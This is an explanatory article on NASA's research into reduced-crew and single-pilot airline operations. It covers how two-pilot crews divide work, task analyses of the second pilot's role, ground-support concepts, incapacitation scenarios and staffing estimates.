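# NASA's Human-Autonomy Teaming Research for Reduced-Crew and Single-Pilot Airline Flight

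## The two-pilot crew and the proposal to reduce it

Airlines fly large passenger aircraft with at least two pilots. Since the early 2010s, researchers, manufacturers and regulators have asked whether one pilot could be enough for part or all of a flight if automation and people on the ground took over some of the second pilot's work. NASA began studying the question in 2012, mainly at its Ames Research Center in California. Pilots and airline staff who tried the early Ames tools distrusted the automation, and the team there turned to the broader problem of how to build automation that cooperates with people much as a good colleague would. They called this human-autonomy teaming (HAT).

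Whatever replaces the second pilot must provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that flights must be at least as safe as they are now with two pilots.

### How an airline crew divides its work

The captain is the pilot in command and has the final say over the flight. The first officer, or co-pilot, is second in command. Whatever their rank, one of the two is the pilot flying at any moment and the other is the pilot monitoring, and they can swap these roles several times in a flight. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and stays engaged in doing so even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. To swap roles, one pilot hands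 over and the other accepts, both aloud.

For example, an aircraft approaching to land may drift above the correct descent path. The pilot monitoring says "one dot high", a reading from the instrument that shows the error, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, an airline's procedures may direct the pilot monitoring to announce "I have control", break off the landing and climb away. The pilot flying may be distracted, or the silence may be the first sign of incapacitation, a partial or complete loss of the ability to do the job.

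Checklists follow similar logic. One pilot reads out an item, and the response gives the actual setting of the switch or system, because "checked" alone is weak evidence that the setting is correct. Both pilots verify the critical items, such as landing gear and flaps before landing. When one pilot programs the flight computer before departure, the other independently confirms the entries. While the aircraft is moving, only one pilot at a time should be looking down at tasks inside the cockpit. These procedures rely on crew resource management (CRM), in which crews are trained to share information, divide work and challenge errors. US airlines may not use a pilot who has not completed CRM training.

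A second pilot does not guarantee good monitoring. The FAA warns that people are poor at sustained vigilance, and that monitoring lapses occur in quiet periods, through boredom or complacency, as well as in busy ones. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites many accidents and incidents in which investigators found inadequate monitoring, including the losses of Colgan Air flight 3407 and Air France flight 447, which both had more than one pilot aboard. A fair comparison therefore has to measure any substitute for the second pilot against the performance of real crews, including their lapses.

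A third professional, the dispatcher, is an airline employee who plans and follows flights from the ground. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the captain and dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning a scheduled flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. During the flight, the captain commands the aircraft while the dispatcher follows its progress and passes on safety information. The dispatcher must cancel or re-plan the flight if either of them thinks it can no longer continue safely as planned. In an emergency that requires immediate action, dispatchers who cannot reach the pilot must declare the emergency and take whatever action they consider necessary.

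One dispatcher looks after about 20 aircraft at a time, according to *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, a paper Matessa, Strybel and colleagues wrote for NASA's programme in the mid-2010s. Dispatchers need the same knowledge of aviation as airline pilots but not the flying skills. They are the obvious people to ask for more help if a pilot leaves the cockpit, though they can currently only advise a crew, not fly its aircraft.

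### From five people to two

Matessa and colleagues write that a typical airliner in the 1950s had five people in its cockpit: a captain, first officer, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements, replaced the navigator. The flight engineer's job, managing the engines and other systems, disappeared last, as those systems became easier to run and monitor.

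The dates vary with the source and the aircraft. *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, places the common five-person cockpit only 50 years earlier, around 1970. Yet its earliest example, the de Havilland Comet of 1952, had a cockpit crew of four because one person served as both navigator and radio operator. The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three crew members, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 had two.

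The captain and first officer now do the work of the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer, with equipment that has made it far lighter. US regulations still require an airline to provide either a licensed navigator or approved equipment that lets each pilot determine the aircraft's position from their own seat when flying outside the 48 contiguous states and unable to fix that position reliably for more than an hour. They also require a flight engineer on heavy aircraft of types approved before 1964.

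Matessa and colleagues describe single-pilot flight as the next phase of a decades-long trend that has reduced crews from five to two. They say this step will be significantly harder than the earlier ones, and that new cockpit automation alone may not make it safe, because a lone pilot will sometimes need another person to help solve a complex problem and may fall ill. Every earlier reduction removed a specialist and left two people who could each fly the aircraft and check the other. Going to one pilot would remove both that cross-checking and the backup pilot.

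### The two-pilot rule and three ways around it

Section 121.385 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airlines operating under Part 121, which covers the large carriers, to fly with at least two pilots, one in command and the other second in command. Smaller commercial operators fall under Part 135, which requires a second pilot in aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, so flying paying passengers with one pilot is already legal in small aircraft. Under section 121.543, the required pilots must stay at their stations during flight. They may leave for operational duties or to use the lavatory, but a pilot who leaves to rest must have a qualified replacement.

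The case for reducing the two-pilot crew rests on cost savings and a forecast shortage of pilots. ATI estimates that crews account for up to 13% of an airline's operating costs, excluding fuel and propulsion, and that the two pilots make up about two-thirds of crew costs on an aircraft with three cabin attendants. On aircraft with fewer than 100 seats, the share is about three-quarters. Each new ground job or piece of equipment that the change requires would reduce the savings.

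Three terms describe the options, and people often blur them.

- **Reduced-crew operations (RCO)** are flights that carry more than one pilot, but with only one at the controls for part of the flight.
- **Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)** are the European version for long-haul flights, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests.
- **Single-pilot operations (SPO)** are airline flights with one pilot on board, helped by automation, ground staff or both. European documents write SiPO.

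NASA has not always used the terms this way. In one set of slides on "reduced crew operations research", it describes the aim as airliners with only one pilot, which is SPO.

A long overnight flight today may carry two complete two-pilot crews, who take turns so that two pilots are always on duty. Matessa and colleagues propose dropping one of the four pilots, which would cut the flight's pilot cost by a quarter. All three would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, and in cruise one would fly while the other two rest.

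*Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes eMCO as having two pilots in the cockpit for the critical phases of flight and one during cruise while the other sleeps. The ECA, the European pilots' association, opposes eMCO and sees its purpose as extending the legal limits on flight time, because a pilot who gets a longer rest on board may work a longer flight. How long a flight two pilots could operate under eMCO would depend on the new limits regulators set.

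| | Pilots aboard | At the controls in cruise | If that pilot collapses in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul flight today | 4 | 2 | The pilot in the next seat takes over |
| RCO, as Matessa and colleagues propose | 3 | 1 | An alarm calls back two resting pilots |
| eMCO | 2 | 1 | The one resting pilot must wake and return |
| SPO | 1 | 1 | Someone on the ground, or automation, must land the aircraft |

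With RCO and eMCO the spare pilot is still aboard, so the main questions are how the aircraft detects that something is wrong and how soon a sleeping pilot can be fit to fly. Matessa and colleagues note that three pilots could instead take turns so that two were always in the cockpit. That would remove much of the need for equipment to monitor a lone pilot, but the pilots would get much less rest.

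In single-pilot operations (SPO), there is no second pilot on board to wake if help is needed. SPO suits overnight flights poorly because the only pilot would have to stay awake throughout. ATI sees the best market for SPO in low-cost, regional and domestic freight flying, where three-quarters of flights last under two hours. Matessa and colleagues expected adoption to proceed in order of difficulty, from military long-haul reduced-crew operations (RCO) to civil long-haul RCO, then cargo SPO and finally passenger SPO.

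That order has not held up well in Europe, where the long-haul step has stalled. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* laid out plans for rules on large passenger aeroplanes, but the EU regulator has since paused that work, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Unions are campaigning to keep two pilots on every flight.

### Workload and situation awareness

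Airline accidents are too rare for a simulator study to count, so experimenters measure problems that should appear before an accident. Two of these recur throughout the research.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and effort, relative to that person's capacity. The FAA calls an environment high-workload when competing demands force a crew to prioritize its tasks, as happens below 10,000 feet on the way into or out of a busy airport. Researchers mostly measure workload by asking people about it. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has people score a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Eye-tracking provides a check that does not depend on opinion. *Human-Automation Teaming*, an account of the Ames work by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reports both ratings and the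 duration of operators' gazes.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot sees the fuel reading, realises it is too low for the planned route and foresees that the nearest alternative airport will be closed on arrival. One way to test situation awareness is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask questions whose answers the computer has on record. Another is to leave the displays on and time the pilot's replies. Many studies simply ask pilots to rate their own awareness, which is weaker evidence because people don't know what they have missed. The FAA similarly notes that pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has slipped.

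A study needs to measure both workload and the pilot's grasp of the flight, because improving one can worsen the other. Removing a pilot raises the workload of the one who remains. Automation can reduce it, but Matessa and colleagues caution that a captain with too little to do loses track of the flight and is less ready to step in. They would leave the captain some tasks even where a machine could do them. According to ATI, the pilot of a single-pilot airliner must have no more workload than each pilot of a comparable aircraft has now, and just as good a grasp of the flight.

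### NASA's programme from 2012

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia published a cockpit concept for single-pilot flight in 2007. The programme itself began with a meeting at Ames on April 10–12, 2012, where Ames and Langley hosted about 70 people from government, industry and universities. According to NASA, most of them seemed to think single-pilot flight was feasible but disagreed about whether it would save money.

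Ames then built up its simulations in steps, starting close to present practice and changing a little at a time:

- **Autumn 2012:** crews flew with captain and first officer in separate places, to find out what distance did to their teamwork.
- **Autumn 2013:** a first prototype ground station, with new tools for working together, went into a trial with a high-fidelity cockpit simulator.
- **Summer 2014:** ground operators dealt with several aircraft and took on one in difficulty.
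- **Early 2016:** the team demonstrated a station for monitoring and supporting many aircraft at once.
- **Summer 2016:** the teaming tools joined the ground station.

The Ames team then moved the tools into the cockpit, where 12 airline pilots tried them in a simulator. Meanwhile, Langley researchers wrote a 2014 report on how to tell when a pilot has become incapacitated and automation should take control.

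NASA did much of the work with outside partners. Researchers from Ames wrote the concept paper with colleagues from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, California State University Long Beach, the San Jose State University Foundation and the University of Iowa.

By about 2018, the emphasis had shifted from crew size to teamwork with automation in general. Battiste and colleagues ended their account with plans for a software teammate that could learn from its surroundings and for trying the same ideas in urban air mobility, which means flying people and cargo within cities.

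## Task analysis: what the second pilot does

Replacing the second pilot requires knowing what that pilot does. Researchers find this out through task analysis, in which they break the job into separate tasks and record who does each one, when, and what else that person is doing at the time. NASA's analyses examined problems raised at the 2012 meeting at Ames.

### Workload and redundancy

*Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* (Johnson, 2015) lists ten issues that participants at the meeting identified during a day of discussion groups, including certification, legal accountability, training and public acceptance. The issues that concern the cockpit itself are mostly about workload and redundancy. Redundancy here means having a second pilot to check the first and take over.

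The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the difficulties in much the same way in his slides for the meeting, *Human-Automation Interaction in Single Pilot Carrier Operation*. He began with the second pilot's routine tasks, which would fall to the first pilot, and then covered failures: a pilot who collapses, a pilot who resists the takeover, automation that breaks down and a lost link to the ground.

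Earlier decisions to reduce crew size depended largely on workload. According to *The FAA Transport Airplane Directorate perspective on single pilot transports* (Boyd, 2012), Boeing justified flying the 737 without a flight engineer by showing that its pilots had less work than those in the three-person 727. That comparison could support much of the case because the 737 still had two pilots.

Hansman's *Single Pilot Operation*, another set of slides from the meeting, gives the usual target probability of a catastrophic failure as about one in a billion. No single component can guarantee that, so aircraft designers double up passive parts such as wing spars and triple active ones such as the Boeing 777's electronic flight controls. By that standard, a lone pilot is a single component and needs a backup.

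Hansman hypothesized that one pilot could reliably manage normal flights with systems already available or nearly so. One discussion group agreed that normal flights with one pilot were fine. *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations* (Faulhaber, 2019) also places the workload problem mostly in abnormal situations. An analysis of routine flights alone would therefore miss much of what the second pilot is for.

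Johnson writes that pilot incapacitation was perhaps the most controversial subject at the meeting. Some people thought it ruled out single-pilot flight, and others thought it got too much attention. Most considered it extremely important but manageable with live health monitoring and more frequent or more thorough medical examinations.

In NASA's *Breakout Report*, one group preferred a human second pilot in the cockpit as the backup, because that person could respond faster and would know more about the situation. But the group agreed that automation was the most likely replacement in most situations. It said the automation "should essentially never be wrong" and would have to do everything the second pilot does, as well as everything the first pilot does if the first pilot collapsed.

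### How researchers took the job apart

Paul Schutte of NASA Langley followed a two-pilot flight across the country from gate to gate. Schutte (2017), in *Task Analysis of Two Crew Operations in the Flight Deck*, describes how he compiled the tasks from earlier research and operating material, laid them along the schedule of an actual flight and assigned each to the pilot flying or the pilot monitoring. He then coded every task by whether:

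- it was continuous or discrete
- the pilot did it looking up or looking down
- the pilot could do it alongside other tasks
- it duplicated another task.

He also worked through several scenarios in which something went wrong.

Johnson reports that the pilot flying mostly has continuous, heads-up tasks (steering and navigating), while the pilot monitoring has short, heads-down ones involving the radio and aircraft systems. Schutte found choke points near airports, in abnormal situations, before departure and during checklists. He judged heads-up work best for the remaining pilot, continuous control and systems work best for onboard automation, and discrete navigation, radio and systems tasks best for the ground. He matched tasks to whoever seemed suited to them, which leaves open whether a person on the ground could do them in time.

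Wolter and Gore's *A Validated Task Analysis of the Single Pilot Operations Concept* (2015) starts from the tasks of a present-day captain and first officer and rewrites them for a cockpit with one pilot. The analysis draws on interviews with experts and on observation of the Ames experiments and the meetings where they were designed. The final version covers nine entities (the people and systems involved) in six scenarios from the third Ames simulation. Wolter and Gore then used task counts and workload measures to estimate the effect of the change. "Validated" means that experts checked the task lists, not that anyone had shown the new arrangement to be safe.

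In Britain, Don Harris, Neville Stanton and Alison Starr used operational event sequence diagrams, in which each person or system has a column, time runs down the page and lines between columns mark every message or handover. To remove the first officer, the analyst deletes a column and decides what to do with each line that led to it. Some can go to a machine or to someone on the ground. Others, such as the announcement "I have control," are unnecessary with only one pilot. The diagrams are useful for working through these changes, but they can make the single-pilot design look better than it is, because a shorter task list may simply contain fewer checks.

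The same team treated the flight as a network in *Modelling and analysis of single pilot operations in commercial aviation* (Stanton, Harris and Starr, 2014). People and equipment are the points, and their exchanges are the links. An analyst can remove a point or cut a link and see how much of the network still works. Schmid and Stanton report in *The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations* (2019) that system analyses of this sort found a lone pilot without ground support less resilient than the alternatives. That result depends on which links the analyst includes in the network.

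In *Functional requirements for onboard intelligent automation in single pilot operations*, Cummings, Stimpson and Clamann (2016) interviewed experienced airline pilots about what an onboard system would have to reproduce. The pilots described shortcomings in co-pilots as well as qualities they valued, so a designer should not copy everything a co-pilot does. In *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) later used documents, expert interviews and pilot evaluations to write requirements for automation that works as a teammate.

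### Function by function

The table is based on the judgements of these researchers and of the groups at the 2012 meeting, combined with ordinary airline practice. "Present automation" means equipment already in airliners, which is noticeably less capable than laboratory software.

| Function | Present automation | Ground staff | What nothing yet covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing work | Yes, for steering and routine navigation | Could take on separate tasks, such as replanning | Sudden peaks in work before help arrives |
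| Cross-checking | Partly: catches impossible entries | Could check entries and decisions | Immediate checking of everything the pilot does |
| Running checklists | Mostly | Could read them and check the data sent down | Items that need a second person to look |
| Radio | Partly, through text messages | Could handle most calls | Calls during a lost link |
| Spotting a failing colleague | Partly: notices a lack of response | Could question the pilot and watch by video | Reliable detection of subtle or mental decline |
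| Taking over | Partly: flies a programmed route and can land | Could, with remote control | An incapacitated pilot and a lost link together |
| Physical tasks | Very few | Could inspect the aircraft before departure | A second pair of hands in flight |
| Security | Partly: locks and alerts | Could unlock the cockpit door | A pilot who means harm |
| Joint problem-solving | Little | Could, and probably best placed to | A partner who already knows the situation |
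| Training the next captain | No | Partly, through time in both jobs | Years of watching a captain at work |

NASA's *Breakout Group 3* warns that automation tends to reduce a crew's workload when they have little to do and increase it when they are busy, which is when they would most miss a colleague. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) describes CAMMI, a research system intended to correct for this. Its software steered the pilot towards urgent tasks, cleared clutter from the displays and automated minor jobs.

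The second pilot's cross-checking is hard to hand over. Cockpit assistants of the 1990s compared a pilot's inputs with what the situation seemed to call for, but had limited success, which Harris attributes largely to the computers of the time. A flight computer can reject an impossible altitude, but catching a valid altitude that differs from the one the controller gave also requires knowing the clearance. Sheridan saw modelling a person's intentions as a big challenge for any computer meant to cooperate with a pilot. Hansman suggested using a "virtual co-pilot" in an expanded dispatch office to check the pilot's judgement, rather than entries.

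Checklists are among the easiest functions to automate. Matessa and colleagues consider them and simple cross-checks good candidates, provided that the system behaves somewhat like the second pilot it replaces. It should repeat the captain's command, report that it is carrying out the command and say when it has finished. Software can confirm the position of the landing gear directly from a sensor, but it can't do this for items that have no sensor.

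Radio work is also fairly easy to move to the ground, though controllers currently assume that two pilots are listening. UTED's *Single Pilot Operations*, a magazine article, suggests that text messages between controllers and cockpits could relieve a lone pilot, though someone would still have to read, understand and act on them.

Besides catching errors, the pilot monitoring watches for declining mental ability in the other pilot, according to ALPA, the North American pilots' union. One group in 2012 described incapacitation as a spectrum from sleep and sickness through mental disturbance to death. Matessa and colleagues list signs that equipment could detect, such as an abnormal heart rate, a missed radio call, eyes that stop scanning the instruments or a missing control input. They doubted that automation would match a human crewmember's monitoring by the time single-pilot airliners arrived,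 and participants at the meeting were particularly worried about mental incapacitation.

Once a problem is detected, someone has to take command. Matessa and colleagues note that almost any modern airliner can fly a programmed route and land with little human help, but landing after the pilot collapses also means choosing an airport, telling controllers and dealing with whatever else has failed. A ground pilot could do this if the link holds, though Sheridan points out that while most people respond quickly, a few take very long. Hansman raised the possibility of training a flight attendant as the backup pilot, which would mean rethinking the cockpit door. The 2012 groups noticed that off-duty pilots often travel as passengers, but an airline can't count on having one aboard.

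A lot of the second pilot's work is physical. Hansman's list includes:

- adding muscle to the controls after a hydraulic failure
- inspecting the aircraft
- helping with a sick passenger
- helping to evacuate the cabin
- minding the aircraft while the other pilot uses the toilet.

Ground crew could take over the inspection before departure. Matessa and colleagues would instead have the captain walk around the aircraft while a pilot on the ground enters and verifies the data in its flight computers. This would remove the independent check a crew makes today, unless the captain reviews the entries afterwards. For evacuations, one group suggested using another crewmember or training cabin crew differently.

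A second pilot also protects the flight if the first becomes a danger to it. In March 2012, two weeks before the meeting, the captain of JetBlue flight 191 began behaving erratically, and the first officer locked him out of the cockpit and diverted. Sheridan asked how anyone would take control of the same flight if no other pilot were on board. A system that lets the ground overrule a pilot would address this problem, but an attacker might try to use it. Matessa and colleagues warn that ACARS, the long-established text link between aircraft and the ground, had neither authentication nor encryption when they wrote, so an attacker could trick pilots into accepting a false clearance.

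Matessa and colleagues were least willing to give the automation of the mid-2010s the job of working out an unfamiliar problem with the pilot. Harris, writing several years later, thinks advances have made autonomous systems increasingly viable for a single-pilot airliner. He distinguishes automation, which carries out set responses to expected events, from autonomy, which can adapt within limits to events that nobody programmed in advance, as a good co-pilot does.

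The right-hand seat is also where first officers learn to be captains. Schmid and Stanton warn that single-pilot flight would end this apprenticeship. The training proposals they reviewed all involve rotating people between the cockpit and the remote co-pilot's job, and Matessa and colleagues suggest several weeks of flying followed by a week on the ground. With only one seat, every pilot would have to be a captain from the start, but Harris notes that small regional airliners, where some expect single-pilot flight to make the most sense, often have young and inexperienced pilots, especially as first officers.

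### A diversion with two pilots and with one

Suppose that bad weather closes the destination while an airliner is still 200 nautical miles away. With two pilots in the cockpit, the usual division of work gives roughly this sequence:

1. The dispatcher reports the closure. One pilot keeps flying while the other takes the message.
2. The pilot monitoring collects weather and fuel figures for nearby airports, with the dispatcher's help.
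3. Both pilots discuss the options and the captain decides.
4. The pilot monitoring asks the controller for a new route and reads the clearance back. The pilot flying listens.
5. The pilot monitoring enters the route in the flight computer, and the pilot flying checks it before the aircraft follows it.
6. They brief the new approach, run the checklists and land, with the pilot monitoring calling out any deviation.

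Matessa and colleagues set out the same event with only the captain on board:

1. The dispatcher reports the closure, and the captain asks for dedicated support, meaning one ground operator who helps this aircraft and no other.
2. A dispatcher with pilot training hands off all other flights, or else passes this one to a specialist pilot on the ground. Whoever takes the job introduces herself as the ground first officer.
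3. The captain briefs her and assigns her the monitoring role.
4. She consults the Emergency Landing Planner, a NASA tool that ranks airports for a diversion, and proposes its choice. The captain agrees.
5. She gets the new route from the controller and loads it into the aircraft's flight computer from the ground. Both of them confirm it.
6. They begin the arrival briefing 100 nautical miles from the new airport. She arranges for the passengers' arrival with dispatch while the captain tells them what is happening.

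The aircraft lands safely in both versions, but the one-pilot version requires a request, a handover, an introduction and a briefing before any replanning can start. The captain is alone during all of these steps. A ground first officer has to find out the fuel state, the weather and how the captain is doing, which a first officer in the cockpit would already know.

The example is also an easy case, because the link works, a qualified person is free, and everybody agrees with the planner's first choice. If nobody on the ground answered, the captain would have to find an airport, talk to the controller, and reprogram the route one after another, and nobody would be watching the flight while the captain looked down at the computer.

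### Help that is not on the list

Schutte built his lists from earlier research and operating material, so they mainly cover what procedures tell pilots to do. Wolter and Gore came closer to actual practice by watching people work, but only in scenarios the experimenters had chosen. Informal checks, such as a raised eyebrow or a casual "are you happy with that fuel?", are not scheduled but may do as much good as a formal callout. Pilots seated side by side also exchange nods and gestures, which they lose when one of them moves to the ground.

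A colleague's presence can change how a pilot behaves even when neither of them is doing anything. One 2012 group called this peer pressure for professionalism and thought airlines' routine analysis of flight-recorder data might help replace it, but not fully. Another group worried about boredom and the lack of company on a long flight. They compared flying with a computer to flying with someone after an argument, when the two barely speak and the trip is "miserable". Some human co-pilots are like that too, and a task analysis would list the same work for them as for good ones.

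The bigger gap is that the 2012 groups had no figure for how many accidents second pilots had prevented. Analysts can count how often a first officer reads a checklist, but a mistake that someone catches in time seldom leaves much of a record. NASA noted one group's proposal to evaluate how well second pilots catch errors, perhaps using the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which crews send confidential reports of their own mistakes and near misses.

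## Concept studies: replacing the second pilot with ground support

A concept of operations describes who does what on a flight, and with which equipment, in normal operation and when something fails. Matessa and colleagues focused theirs mainly on single-pilot operations (SPO), which they thought posed more new problems than flying with a reduced crew. Johnson reports that two ideas dominated the 2012 meeting. One was cockpit automation intelligent enough to replace the first officer, and the other was a partnership in which people on the ground take on many of the first officer's tasks. Langley led the work on the cockpit and Ames led the work on the ground, and Johnson concluded that SPO would ultimately need both.

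NASA Ames reasoned that a flight would meet its safety goals if a ground operator could work with the aircraft and its pilot as effectively as a first officer does today. Unlike a first officer, a ground operator can lose contact with the pilot, so the concept also has to cover flights that the ground can't reach.

In *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for EASA, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) also considered simpler options. They rejected flying today's airliners unchanged with one pilot, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for the small aircraft that already fly this way. They also saw problems with using a flight attendant as the backup pilot, as Hansman had suggested, because every flight would need an attendant who stayed proficient as a pilot without regularly flying the aircraft.

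### Four operating conditions

Matessa and colleagues sort flights by whether the pilot is well and whether the flight is otherwise normal. A flight might be off-nominal because of a failed system, bad weather or a closed airport.

| | Flight normal | Flight off-nominal |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot well** | The captain commands, cockpit automation gives most of the help, and the ground does occasional small jobs | The captain commands and asks for dedicated support, and one ground operator acts as first officer |
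| **Pilot incapacitated** | A ground operator takes command and lands the aircraft through its automation | A ground operator takes command with help from others on the ground. If the link is down too, cockpit automation lands the aircraft alone |

The weather diversion in the previous section is one of their examples of a healthy captain on an off-nominal flight. In another, a low fuel pressure light comes on. The captain calls her dispatcher, who sees the same fault in data sent down from the aircraft. He is also a qualified ground pilot, so he hands off his other flights and becomes her first officer. She gives him the flying and every other cockpit task while she works through the fuel checklist. The checklist doesn't fix the problem, so they agree to land early, and he finds an airport, declares an emergency and loads the new route. His help frees the captain to think, but if the link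 failed while he was flying, nobody would be watching the autopilot until she noticed.

In their example of a captain who gradually falls ill, the dispatcher first gets an alert on screen. The captain says she may have mild food poisoning, and her heart rate and blood pressure are normal. Half an hour later, cameras detect vomiting and she stops answering calls. The dispatcher asks the senior flight attendant, who can't reach her either, and then sees that the captain has missed expected control inputs. The dispatcher takes command and unlocks the cockpit door from the ground so that the cabin crew can carry the captain out. The flight continues to its planned destination.

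The example has two weaknesses. The ground pilot does not declare an emergency, although Matessa and colleagues say elsewhere that they expect every incapacitation to be a declared emergency. The ground pilot also flies on with an unresponsive captain, whereas in their reduced-crew example the aircraft diverts to the nearest suitable airport with medical facilities when a resting pilot takes over.

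The other weakness is the time available to the dispatcher, who has more than half an hour to work out what is wrong. That is possible in cruise but not near the ground, where ringing the cabin would be too slow. Rutten and colleagues write that during take-off and landing, the aircraft must detect incapacitation almost instantly, have some built-in protection of its flight path, or both.

The hardest case combines an incapacitated pilot with a lost link:

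1. The dispatcher stops receiving data from one aircraft, while the links to all the others still work. Other ways of calling it fail too, and the dispatcher warns air traffic control.
2. Software on board detects that the captain is incapacitated and the link is down. It sets the aircraft's radar identification code to 7600, which means radio failure, and then to 7700, which means emergency.
3. The software alerts the senior flight attendant, runs the Emergency Landing Planner (ELP) to choose an airport and loads the route.
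4. The dispatcher runs the same planner on the ground, sees that the aircraft's new track matches its suggestion and tells controllers where the flight is probably going.
5. Controllers give it priority. The aircraft lands itself and stops on the runway, and the flight attendant phones the airline.

Running the same planner on the aircraft and on the ground lets ground operators predict what the aircraft will do. This works only while both copies have similar data, and the weather information on board may go out of date after the link fails.

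Johnson therefore requires cockpit automation that can land the aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated and the link is lost. Rutten and colleagues similarly conclude that a single-pilot airliner must in practice be capable of autonomous flight, and that the pilot's added value would be in making decisions when something unforeseen happens. A ground pilot would presumably also be useful mostly for such decisions.

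The double failure would be extremely rare if the two events were unrelated, but an electrical fire could fill the cockpit with smoke and cut the radios at the same time. Matessa and colleagues also want the captain and ground operator to be able to land if the automation fails. They give no example in which the captain is incapacitated and the automation fails, which would leave the ground operator with few ways to command the aircraft.

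### Three jobs on the ground

Ground staff would share three functions:

- **Conventional dispatch** is today's job of planning and following many flights.
- **Distributed support** is routine help for several normal flights at once, such as reading a checklist, cross-checking an entry, diagnosing a caution light or working out how much fuel a delay would use.
- **Dedicated support** is sustained help for one aircraft in difficulty, for example after an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure. It includes taking command from an incapacitated captain.

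Distributed support depends on tasks that are short and can wait, so that one person can do them in turn. Matessa and colleagues think dispatchers certified for the aircraft type would need little or no special training to provide it. Dedicated support requires essentially the skills of an airline pilot, because the operator may have to change the route in the aircraft's flight computer or send speed, altitude and heading commands to its autopilot.

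### Hybrid operators, specialists and harbor pilots

An airline could train every ground operator to do all three jobs, making them what Matessa and colleagues call hybrid operators. When a flight gets into difficulty, the operator who has followed it since before departure stays with it and hands the other flights to colleagues. The captain works with someone who already knows the flight, but the colleagues may need briefings on as many as 19 other aircraft. Every operator also needs pilot skills and a station that can control an aircraft remotely.

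In a specialist unit, ground associates handle dispatch and distributed support, while a smaller number of ground pilots stand by for aircraft that need dedicated support. When an aircraft needs it, the associate briefs a ground pilot, who takes over that aircraft. The associate keeps the other flights and loosely monitors the transferred one in case it needs dispatch help. This arrangement requires fewer pilots and fewer expensive stations, but the ground pilot starts out knowing almost nothing about the flight. Ames later tested in a simulator whether this was a weakness.

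According to Schmid and Stanton, only NASA's concept, among those they compared, varied how ground operators were organised. Rutten and colleagues found no publication that specified a design for the ground stations or described operator training in detail. They think shift changes would probably resemble those in air traffic control, where the incoming controller watches the last five to ten minutes of the outgoing controller's shift and gets a briefing. They also warn that little is known about how boredom and sudden jumps in workload affect ground operators.

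A harbor pilot would assist flights from the ground only near a busy airport, as a ship's pilot does at a port. According to NASA's notes, a discussion group at the 2012 meeting suggested the idea because of transmission delays at remote facilities. Someone based near the airport could use a short, direct radio path and would know the local routes and procedures. The group also asked whether harbor pilots should work for the FAA instead of an airline.

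In Matessa and colleagues' example of an arrival at Chicago O'Hare, the harbor pilot studies the aircraft's displays, then calls the captain about 100 nautical miles before the descent begins. The captain explains the plan and usually assigns the harbor pilot the monitoring role. From there to the gate, the harbor pilot handles the radio and enters data in the flight computer while the captain controls the aircraft. On departure, a harbor pilot joins the captain for the dispatcher's briefing and leaves once the aircraft reaches cruising altitude. This restores a two-person crew for the parts of the flight where Schutte found choke points.

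Matessa and colleagues classify the harbor pilot role as distributed support, though the harbor pilot in their example stays with one aircraft throughout the arrival. It is hard to see how that person could help several aircraft at once. The classification greatly affects how many harbor pilots an airline would need.

### How many people 100 aircraft need

Today, an airline with 100 aircraft in the air needs 200 pilots and five dispatchers on duty, assuming one dispatcher for every 20 aircraft. That makes 205 people, though Matessa and colleagues give the total as about 210.

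If a ground pilot replaced each first officer, the airline would still need 205 people (100 captains, 100 ground pilots and the same five dispatchers) and would also have to pay for ground stations and data links. Matessa and colleagues see little merit in this arrangement. Rutten and colleagues call continuous one-to-one support unrealistic for the same reason and add that it complicates communication between the two pilots.

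At the other extreme, automation could replace the first officer entirely. That would halve the number of people, but Matessa and colleagues think developing it could cost as much as it saved. They favour something in between, with significantly fewer people than now and much less automation than a full electronic first officer would need. The difference in automation may be smaller than they suggest, because their single-pilot aircraft must already be able to choose an airport and land by itself.

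| Arrangement for 100 aircraft | Pilots on board | Ground pilots | Dispatchers or ground associates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 0 | 5 | 205 |
| One ground pilot per aircraft | 100 | 100 | 5 | 205 |
| Automation replaces the first officer | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Illustration: 5 shared ground pilots | 100 | 5 | 5 | 110 |
| Illustration: 20 shared ground pilots | 100 | 20 | 5 | 125 |

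The illustrations assume that an associate who also provides distributed support can still follow 20 flights. That is probably optimistic, but even if each followed ten, the unit would need only five more associates.

Five shared ground pilots would almost always be enough for 100 aircraft if each aircraft had a 1% chance of needing dedicated support at any given moment, independently of the others. The 1% is a made-up figure, equivalent to one hour of dedicated support for every 100 hours flown. The chance that exactly k of the 100 aircraft need help is then C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k aircraft from 100. Adding up the results for zero to five aircraft gives 99.95%, so five ground pilots would be too few about 0.05% of the time, or a little under five hours a year if 100 aircraft were always flying. Four would be too few about 0.3%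 of the time, and three about 1.8%.

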